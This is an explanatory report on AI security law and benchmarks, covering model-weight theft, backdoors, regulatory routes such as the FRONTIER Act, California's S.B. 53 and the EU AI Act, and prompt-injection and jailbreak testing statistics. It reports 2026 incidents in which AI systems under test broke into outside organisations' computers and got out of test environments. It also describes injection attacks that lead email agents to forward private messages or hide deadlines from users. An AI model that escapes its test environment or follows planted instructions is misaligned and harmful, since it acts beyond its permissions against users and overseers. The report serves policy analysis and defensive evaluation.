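# Security Benchmarks and Security Disclosure in AI Law: How the Requirements Work and What They Achieve

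## What is being secured, and what the law can ask for

AI security is the protection of AI models, and the systems around them, against theft, tampering and hostile manipulation. Legislatures began regulating it in the mid-2020s, when the European Union and several US states, including California, New York and Illinois, passed laws for frontier developers. These companies train models above a computing threshold set in the law, often 10^26 arithmetic operations, though the EU's threshold is lower. Depending on the law, a developer may have to follow a security standard, test its systems, or publish how it guards its models. The same laws usually also cover AI safety, which concerns the harm a powerful model might do in anyone's hands or by itself. Security is the narrower task of keeping attackers away from the model and its controls.

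*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, covers nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026. Eight of them call for physical or digital measures against unauthorised access. However, "security measures" can refer to quite different assets and obligations, so the texts agree less than that count suggests.

### What an attacker may want

The most obvious target for theft is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work. Someone who copies them can run the model, though they also need its architecture, the layout of the network, which they may be able to infer from the weights. Theft is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation, training OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running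 a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At that price, the money spent on training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A stolen copy runs without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and nobody can recall it. By 2024, the weights of at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked. If a developer publishes its weights for anyone to download, it no longer needs to protect them from being copied.

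A rival may be more interested in how to build the next model than in the finished one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats training methods and design know-how as a separate target. According to the paper, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so a stolen method can greatly reduce the hardware a rival needs. Methods are also harder to secure than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, chat channels and researchers' memories, and can leak through a conference talk or a dinner conversation.

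Other attackers tamper with a model without taking anything. If they can alter the training data or the weights, they may plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input triggers it. The developer may notice no loss. The US government looks for backdoors in foreign systems. *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists them and "other covert, malicious behavior" among the things NIST's AI centre examines in adversaries' models.

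Security also includes control of a model already in use. Many models now run as agents, which read email, browse the web and operate software on a user's behalf. An attacker can put instructions in a web page or message that an agent will read. If the agent follows them, the attacker acts with the user's permissions without breaking into the developer's network. In January and February 2026, according to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST began an initiative on standards for agents and asked the public for information on how to secure them.

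### Where ordinary company security stops

Much of the defence relies on established information security practices. RAND regards existing information security frameworks as a strong foundation, and the leading developers use them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft that found a mix of references, including NIST's general catalogue of security controls (SP 800-53) and SOC 2, an accountants' scheme for examining service companies. Neither is specific to AI. Basic lapses still matter. *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026), a statement from the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, draws on post-incident reports about a 2026 breach involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face. It concludes that longstanding practices such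 as stronger sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment, could have prevented or limited the breach.

Familiar defences are inadequate in several respects, one of which is the strength of the attacker they can stop. Companies do not usually plan for a high-priority operation by a foreign intelligence service, but RAND argues that developers of frontier models have to. RAND therefore grades protection in numbered security levels, each matched to the strongest class of attacker it should stop. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study, lists five levels and 38 distinct ways of getting at the weights. The upper levels would require a company to work very differently from normal. To protect training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities, government-standard vetting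 of staff and limits on researchers' travel. A company may need state help to put some of these measures in place.

A second difficulty is that the company must protect the model's weights while using them. A firm can lock the master copy of a secret formula in a vault, but a commercial model must serve customers over the internet at all hours, so its weights have to sit on machines that are at least indirectly reachable. Their size helps a little, since a frontier model's weights run to terabytes and a large transfer is easier to notice.

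Access controls also do little against manipulation of the model itself, because they only restrict who may read a file or open a program. An agent that reads an email containing malicious instructions is authorized to read it, and the failure occurs when the agent follows those instructions. RAND deliberately limited its study to theft of the weights and named the integrity of the model and the misuse of legitimate access as separate problems. A developer could therefore reach a high level on RAND's scale and still sell an agent that an outsider can easily hijack.

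### Meeting a standard, taking a test, disclosing

Laws can respond to all this by imposing one or more of three duties, which public debate often treats as one. A hypothetical developer, Northmoor, illustrates how much they differ. Northmoor keeps the weights of its best model in one data centre, where any of 40 engineers can copy them without asking anyone. It sells the model as an agent that handles customers' email.

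Suppose first that the law requires Northmoor to meet a security standard that forbids anyone to copy weights without a colleague's approval. Northmoor is in breach until it changes its systems, even if it publicly admits the problem. It might then show compliance by signing an attestation, which is its own statement that it meets the requirement, or the law might demand an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether it does.

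Now suppose the law requires a test and a report of the result. Northmoor hires testers, who send the agent 1,000 emails containing planted instructions, and 120 of the emails get it to forward private messages. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, is 12%. Northmoor fulfills its duty by reporting that figure, however alarming it is, unless the law also sets a pass mark, which would turn the test into a standard. The result also depends on how the law describes the test. If the testers may study Northmoor's filter and rewrite their emails to get past it, which is called an adaptive attack, the same agent might fail 450 times out of 1,000.

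A duty of disclosure requires a company to provide information, but not to change its practices. Security disclosure covers what a company tells the public or a regulator about its practices, test results or incidents. Practices usually appear in a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and reduces severe risks, including how it secures its weights. Northmoor could truthfully write in its framework that 40 engineers can each copy the weights without help. It would comply with the law, but its weights would still be easy to steal. If one of the 40 then left with a copy, that would probably count as a critical safety incident, an event that an AI law requires a developer to report, though the definition differs from law to law. Incident reporting has an older model in breach notification laws, which require an organisation to tell the people affected,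 and often a regulator, when it exposes personal data.

Conversely, a developer with excellent defences still breaks a disclosure law if it publishes nothing. Duties on the same subject can also vary by state. CSIS reports that California's S.B. 53 requires developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, while Illinois's S.B. 315 requires them to use one. Bills often combine several duties. The full name of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight of frontier AI, includes transparency, independent evaluation and reporting.

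Companies also submit models to tests that no law requires. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let the government's AI centre evaluate models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. NIST describes these partnerships as voluntary, so a company that withdrew would at most breach its agreement.

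### Security benchmarks and capability benchmarks

Under such agreements, the US government mostly tests how dangerous a model could be rather than how well it is protected. A security benchmark is a repeatable test or graded scale for comparing the security of AI systems or their developers. Northmoor's 12% could come from such a benchmark, and RAND's five levels are another example. A capability benchmark measures what a model can do, such as how many software flaws it can find and exploit.

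Official language blurs the difference between protecting a model from theft and assessing what it can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, has "security" in its title, but the "classified benchmarking process" it instructs agencies to develop assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before wider release to trusted partners. The order states that this section does not authorize mandatory licensing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on draft guidance about "uplift", the extra help a model gives to a person attempting a task. Neither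 document sets out a way to measure whether someone could steal a model's weights.

The two measurements belong together in policy. A model that can break into power stations deserves stronger protection than one that can't, and RAND expects developers to match protection to assessed risk. But the capability score only determines how much protection is appropriate. If Northmoor's model came top in the government's classified tests, the 40 engineers would still have their access, and the theft would matter more. A House bill that Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, described in 2026 would separate the tasks. Research centres would test models for capabilities and weaknesses, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would examine how companies protect their weights.

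### Who writes the standards

In the United States the main author is NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Its AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). President Trump had ordered agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The centre's tasks include developing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping industry draft voluntary standards.

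The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. It had no permanent leader that November and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had come to report informally to the White House. A legislature that wants to rely on the centre's guidance would have to consider how little of it there may be and who can influence it.

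Elsewhere, committees of companies, governments and specialists do this work. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission jointly published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI work, and covers processes and responsibilities more than particular defences. ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, has issued baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. CEN and CENELEC, which bring together Europe's national standards bodies, are drafting standards to accompany the EU's AI Act.

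None of these bodies can compel developers to follow its standards, which become binding only through a law, a contract or a regulator. Mitch and colleagues studied US regimes that make standards binding in different ways. Federal health privacy law binds those who handle patients' records, a clause in Pentagon contracts holds defence suppliers to cybersecurity requirements, and the payment card industry runs its own standard for protecting card data. European law often takes a softer approach, the presumption of conformity, under which anyone who follows a recognised standard is treated as meeting the law unless someone shows otherwise.

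### Whether to legislate

The argument for binding rules starts with who bears the loss when security fails. If criminals steal a model and use it against hospitals, much of the damage falls on the hospitals and their patients. Customers also cannot see which company guards its servers better, so good security wins few sales. Mitch and colleagues add that developers in a race may think security slows their progress, and may invest even less in it if they suspect that their rivals are not investing either. They offer little evidence that developers have actually cut corners, only a press report of what former employees had said. They have stronger evidence about the companies' own policies, which differ in their thresholds and promised controls and were not legally binding when the researchers compared them.

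However, developers already have strong reasons to protect property worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and many have the money and skill to do it. Strict rules cost small firms proportionally more than large ones and may keep newcomers out. They may also slow domestic companies while foreign competitors carry on. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge these risks, and judge that the regime with the strongest security would also put the heaviest burden on industry. Detailed rules also become outdated. Mitch and colleagues left specific controls out of their model regimes because good practice was still changing, and a legislature cannot quickly revise controls written into a statute. Lawmakers also have little history to draw on, since no model theft has yet shown what the worst case looks like, as accidents have for nuclear power. Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues would therefore limit new legislation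 to risks that incidents have already demonstrated and to gaps in existing law.

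## How a statute turns a security standard into a duty

A legislature that wants companies to follow a published security standard can do so through several legal routes. These differ in who writes the detailed requirement, whom it binds, and what happens when the standard becomes outdated. The last difference is important for AI because methods of attack can change within months, while a statute may stand for decades.

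### Agency rules

The most direct way to turn a security standard into a duty is for the legislature to state an aim and order an agency to write the rules. Every company within the statute's definition must then obey them. The agency can revise the rules without a new vote in the legislature, but it may fail to do so. The US Department of Homeland Security used to hold high-risk chemical plants to 18 security standards. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found the department had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for the plants in more than a decade, and that some plants no longer considered the standards relevant to them. The statute behind the standards expired in 2023, and the department lost its power to enforce them.

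The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) would have applied this route to model weights. Section 7 would have ordered the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to "develop or identify" cybersecurity standards for protecting weights and other sensitive information. Developers of models above 10^26 operations would have had to implement them or face fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill gave officials one year to issue several other standards, but it set no deadline for the cybersecurity standards and did not require CISA to keep them up to date. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced it in December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

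### A worked example: the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026 as H.R. 9925, takes a less direct approach. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed it with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that its sponsors drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

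The bill would cover Northmoor, the hypothetical developer whose 40 engineers can each copy the weights, if the company had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. Section 3 gives a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks. The regulations must address every topic listed in section 4, including cybersecurity that protects nonpublic weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. One year after enactment, Northmoor, if covered, would have to publish a framework and comply with it. The Under Secretary would review the regulations at least once a year.

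The effect on the 40 engineers depends on what "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" means, which the bill does not settle. Section 4 requires "information relating to how" a developer handles cybersecurity. On a narrow reading, the regulations could only specify what the document has to explain, and Northmoor could keep its existing arrangements as long as it described them. On a broader reading, the regulations could require particular protections, such as a second person's approval for every copy, and Northmoor would be in breach until it introduced them.

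It also contains no benchmarks. Independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the Under Secretary, would supply them. The very largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months, would have to hire these organisations. An applicant for a licence would submit a plan listing the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it proposes to use and explaining how it would keep them current. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if new technology made the verifier's methods obsolete.

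Under this arrangement, a verifier that used an outdated test would lose its business. Private testers can also change a benchmark faster than a government department can amend a regulation. However, two verifiers might use different benchmarks, so their favourable verdicts may not mean the same thing. The verifiers would also judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, not whether its security is adequate. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a theft that only gave a rival a valuable model would not count.

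The bill could also come to cover too few models. The Under Secretary can raise, but not lower, the computing threshold that determines which models count as frontier models. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so models as dangerous as those the bill was meant to cover could eventually fall below the threshold.

The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early December 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. On 4 December the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, published a rival proposal, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys the systems it covers. The group noted that no federal law yet required developers to evaluate risks before release.

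### A named standard copied into law

A legislature or agency can instead adopt a standard that an outside body has already written, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The state then decides who must comply with it.

The US electricity industry developed a similar system in stages. After a blackout in 1965, it created a body now called NERC, which wrote voluntary reliability standards. According to Mitch and colleagues, some utilities never fully followed them, and NERC itself asked for legal powers. Congress granted those powers in 2005, after the grid's largest blackout. NERC still drafts the standards, but they bind everyone who runs the high-voltage grid once the federal energy regulator approves them. This system draws on engineers who know the equipment, but it also lets the industry write its own obligations. A government review found that NERC's cybersecurity standards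 did not fully cover the good practice set out by a leading standards organisation.

When a US federal agency incorporates a document by reference, it adopts one edition. Later editions have no legal force until the agency amends its regulation. This prevents a private committee from changing the law by revising the document, but it can leave companies legally required to follow an edition that the committee has replaced.

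### Presumption of conformity in the European Union

The EU's AI Act separates the legal duty from the technical detail. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control critical infrastructure, to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but it doesn't set a test or a passing score. It lists attacks that developers must guard against where relevant, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause model errors.

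CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are supposed to supply the detail. When the European Commission accepts a standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal, and the text becomes a "harmonised standard". Under Article 40, a developer that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but every developer of a high-risk system must satisfy Article 15, and one that doesn't use the standard must show by other means that it does so. If the standard becomes outdated, the standards bodies can revise it and the Commission can withdraw the old reference without amending the Act. The Commission may also write its own specifications if the standards bodies fail to deliver.

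So far the difficulty has been getting the standards written. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards were late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on new dates of December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

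The most powerful general-purpose models come under a separate chapter with an earlier timetable. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of models with "systemic risk" to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. Until a harmonised standard covers this duty, providers can rely on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. One chapter of the Code covers measures against theft of model weights.

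The Code has weaker legal standing than a harmonised standard. A company can use it to demonstrate compliance, but is not presumed to comply because it follows the Code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by the duty and must show the Commission that it has adequate alternative ways to meet it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that fail to meet the duty. The Act also requires the EU's AI Office to encourage revision of the Code as standards emerge.

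### A duty to explain

California's S.B. 53, in force since January 2026, names no standard. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice, and how it secures unreleased model weights. The developer must also follow its framework, so in effect it writes its own legal requirement.

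A statute that only requires developers to explain how they have taken security standards into account contains little that can go out of date. When NIST publishes a better standard, a developer need only explain how it has taken that one into account, and it may conclude that its existing controls are good enough. A company that promises modest controls can therefore comply more easily than one that promises strict controls and then fails to meet them, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

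New York and Illinois have passed laws comparable to California's S.B. 53. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The effect of such general wording depends largely on how officials apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing S.B. 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The FRONTIER Act also has developers explain how they incorporate "widely-accepted" practices, and it adds a federal official who could set a minimum.

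### A condition of government purchasing

A government can also impose security requirements as a customer, through terms that bind only companies that want the contract. FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services for government use, works this way, and Mitch and colleagues sketch an extension of it for AI developers with high, medium and low tiers of protection. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can decline the contract if meeting the terms would cost more than federal business is worth. The government then loses a supplier, and the developer's model weights are no safer than before. Officials may also be unable to process applications as fast as they arrive. FedRAMP fell behind as more cloud companies applied, and some agencies used services that it had not authorised.

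In principle a buyer can update its terms with each new contract. The Pentagon's standard clause used to require suppliers to follow whichever edition of a NIST catalogue, SP 800-171, was in force when it invited bids. In May 2024, just before NIST issued a third revision, the Pentagon ended this automatic updating and held suppliers to the second revision to give them time to adjust.

### A defence in court

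Some laws reward companies for following a security standard but do not require them to. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach if its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as those of NIST and ISO. When the framework's publisher revises it, the business has a year to conform to the new version. Connecticut allows six months and protects businesses only against punitive damages, the extra sums a court may award as punishment. These laws handle revisions more neatly than most statutes because they refer to outside frameworks and set deadlines for adopting new versions.

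A defence is useful only if somebody can sue, and courts have little settled law on who is liable when an AI agent breaks into a computer system. Congress is considering proposals to expand liability and to limit it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). A House Democrat has floated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). A Senate telecommunications bill would limit the liability of major technology firms and the states' power to act against them. The privacy group EPIC calls that bill dangerous at a time when AI is uncovering software flaws at an alarming rate (*Now is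 Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*). If liability grows, developers will have more reason to want a defence like Ohio's and to care which standard it names.

### Prescriptive, outcome-based and risk-informed rules

On any of these routes, someone has to decide how precise the requirement should be. A prescriptive rule specifies how a company must protect something. It might forbid anyone at Northmoor to copy the weights without a colleague's approval. An outcome-based rule specifies the result and leaves the method to the company. It might require Northmoor to ensure that no single employee can remove the weights, whether through approvals, limits on data transfers or special hardware. A risk-informed rule adjusts the requirement to the threat. It might require little while Northmoor's model is mediocre and much more once the model can find and exploit serious software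 flaws.

Mitch and colleagues compared seven US security regimes and interviewed people who work with such rules. One security manager said the precise rules for handling classified information were easy to understand and follow. Other interviewees found prescriptive rules too rigid, and warned that companies tick the boxes and assume they are secure. Prescriptive rules work best where companies have similar systems, as in the payment card industry. Even there, a company may substitute another measure if it can show that the measure protects as well.

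Flexible rules suit more varied settings. A requirement to build a fence makes sense around an isolated chemical plant, but not around a university laboratory in the middle of an open campus, where controlling access to the building would do more good. But flexible rules require more supervision, because someone competent must judge whether each company's plan is good enough, and two auditors may disagree. Small firms may struggle to write a plan at all. Small medical practices, for example, had difficulty completing the risk assessments required under federal health privacy law.

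The last problem matters less for frontier developers, which are few and mostly rich. Detailed rules that no longer fit their systems would also hurt them more than most. The case for flexible rules in AI is therefore fairly strong, if the regulator has enough expertise to reject a poor plan. Mitch and colleagues propose a mixture of all three types for a government-run regime, with protection against foreign states as one of its explicit goals. The chemical programme combined the types by using the quantity of dangerous chemicals on a site to determine whether the rules applied, then letting each covered plant choose how to meet the required outcomes.

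### Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary route

Executive Order 14409, the White House's order of 2 June 2026 on AI innovation and security, takes none of these routes. It combines the classified benchmarking described earlier with early government access that developers may grant or refuse. Tews (2026), in *Can Cybersecurity Policy Keep Up with AI?*, still asked whether a voluntary framework could become coercive in practice.

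On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, argued that the government had in effect created a licensing system. A developer that declines to cooperate risks having an official take its product off the market under a different law.

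Two episodes are too few to establish that there is a settled system, and the government could have intervened under export law without the order. But Lawfare's argument is a persuasive account of the pressure on developers. It also points to a disadvantage of informal control. The U.S. Senate bill of 2024 would have openly allowed an official to prohibit a model's deployment, with prison for anyone who knowingly defied the ban. It would also have limited each review to 90 days and given the developer a right to an explanation, a second review and an appeal. The voluntary framework's benchmark, by contrast, is classified, and The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release details of how the framework operated. Developers can hardly prepare for a benchmark they have not seen, and this secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether it is out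 of date.

### Established practice or new standards for AI

The Electronic Frontier Foundation thinks lawmakers should start from the security practices that engineers already know. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) bases this case on a series of incidents in 2026 in which AI systems under test broke into other organisations' computers, including those of Hugging Face and the website of Australia's healthcare system. It reports that the companies tested frontier systems on internet-connected machines without basic precautions, and monitored them so poorly that most of the incidents went unnoticed until long afterwards. Industry groups also prefer existing guidance, for their own reasons. Their *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* asks the administration to build on that guidance rather than duplicate or fragment earlier work.

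Supporters of binding government standards draw a different lesson from the same incidents. They argue that companies should not set their own rules when some of the world's richest skipped precautions that every security engineer knows, and that companies will disclose only what they choose to if disclosure is voluntary. They want the government to set enforceable standards and require independent audits. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had taken a milder position in *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms*, which advised that federal AI policy should "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices" and that some measures should be compulsory, depending on the risk.

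The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what a rule requires and the other whether it is binding. A statute could make old-fashioned sandboxing and monitoring compulsory, and the Foundation's evidence suggests that advice alone did not get companies to use them. Its evidence is weaker on whether established practice is enough, because the incidents involved AI systems that got out of a test environment. They provide little evidence about how to keep a foreign intelligence service away from the weights or stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden in an email, and ordinary company security was not built for either.

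Congress has not chosen between these approaches. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill in September 2026. Senator Maria Cantwell proposed her own framework in October. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a response from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. Many supporters of binding standards instead want a federal minimum that states may exceed.

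The Massachusetts Senate has approved a clause that would require outside evaluators to check the most powerful models for catastrophic dangers. The House version of the bill lacks the clause, and negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July. The clause will lapse unless both chambers pass it by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

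## Tests of how well AI models and agents resist attack

A law that makes developers test their models against attack can only be as good as the tests. Most existing tests cover one of two kinds of manipulation. In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model gives help it would normally refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an agent will read, as Northmoor's testers did with their 1,000 emails.

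### How researchers build a benchmark

Designers of these tests first decide what the attacker knows and controls. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. Contestants could write text in one place, such as the body of an email the agent would open, but could not change the user's request. They saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Real attackers rarely know that much, so the researchers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. This bound holds only if real attackers are no more skilled than the contestants.

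The competition had 41 tasks for agents that used tools such as email, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. Each task paired an ordinary request with a closely related harmful action. In one, the user asks about urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

Attacks may come from a fixed list, a program that rewrites its attempts, or people. In this test, people wrote them, competing for $40,000 in prizes. The attacks were adaptive because contestants could watch how an agent responded and try again. The organisers hid the models' names to stop contestants from targeting a particular company.

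In most of the tasks, an attack then had to satisfy two judges to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model graded the agent's final message, mainly on whether it hid this from the user.

The usual score is the attack success rate, or successes divided by attempts. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging after seeing the agent's response, and succeeded 8,648 times. The researchers divided by all attempts, which gives 3.2%, but dividing by submissions gives 12.8%. A statute that mentions an "attack success rate" without defining an attempt would let a developer pick the lower figure.

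### What a success rate means for an attacker

Suppose Northmoor improves its email agent, and only 12 of the next 1,000 attacks succeed, a rate of 1.2%. An attacker who can send many emails needs only one to work. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

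1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.012 and k = 100, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.988^100, or about 70%. The 1.2% is an estimate based on 12 successes in 1,000 tries, which give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.1%, so the chance over 100 tries could plausibly be anything from 50% to 88%.

A test with no successful attacks also leaves uncertainty about the true success rate. If 300 attempts on Northmoor's agent all failed, the rate could still be nearly 1%, because an agent with a 1% rate would withstand 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The rule of three approximates this 95% upper bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial,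 the upper bound is about 2.3%.

The rule of three bounds the success rate only for attacks like those in the test. For an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, it would put the rate below 0.05%, but Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, warned that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's figures for an older model. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The measured rates are probably lower because some tasks are much harder to attack than others, so many of the extra attempts go to tasks where attacks keep failing. The formula shows why a small rate matters, but testers should measure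 the rate at 100 attempts instead of calculating it from the rate at one.

### What this means for a legal pass mark

A rule that attacks must succeed "less than 1% of the time" is incomplete unless it also specifies how many tries the attacker gets and the required confidence level. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate per try is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 attempts, all of which fail. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 failed attempts.

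Small tests can let weak systems through. Suppose the law accepted any agent that resisted 100 attack attempts. An agent that fails against 1.2% of attacks would pass about 30% of the time. If its developer could run the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing would rise to about two in three. The law would therefore have to set the number of attempts and require developers to report every run.

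Small tests are also poor at comparing systems. Shaw (2026) calculated in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* that reliably detecting even a large drop in attack success rate, from 60% to 35%, takes 62 attack scenarios per system, more than the 43 in the study's benchmark.

Tests with a pass mark also need to measure usefulness, because an agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, attacks compromised Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 8.4% of runs, a low figure for that test. But the share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present. A rule based only on successful attacks would not account for that loss, which a customer would notice.

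### Recent scores for agents

Attacks succeeded against every model in the Gray Swan competition, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the contestants did not run out of attacks that worked. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also beat each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the sampled attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. NIST, whose AI centre took part, regards such competitions as a unique way to assess how systems hold up under attack.

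Newer models resist attack better. In a Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. Anthropic has since described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on its external prompt injection benchmark. Resistance also depends on the route of attack. For OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks made directly through chat and 3.77% for attacks hidden in material that an agent processed.

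### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that develops shared AI benchmarks, released a test of how well AI models resist jailbreaks in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, assume an attacker who can send a model only one text message. The test does not cover longer conversations, images or agents.

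The test uses 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories such as violent crime, indiscriminate weapons, privacy and hate. The team tried about 12,000 prompts from a public collection on 12 models. It kept those that at least two models had answered unsafely, as evidence that the prompts could produce harmful answers. It then favoured prompts that most models had handled safely, because testing an attack requires prompts that models normally handle safely. Two reviewers made the final choice.

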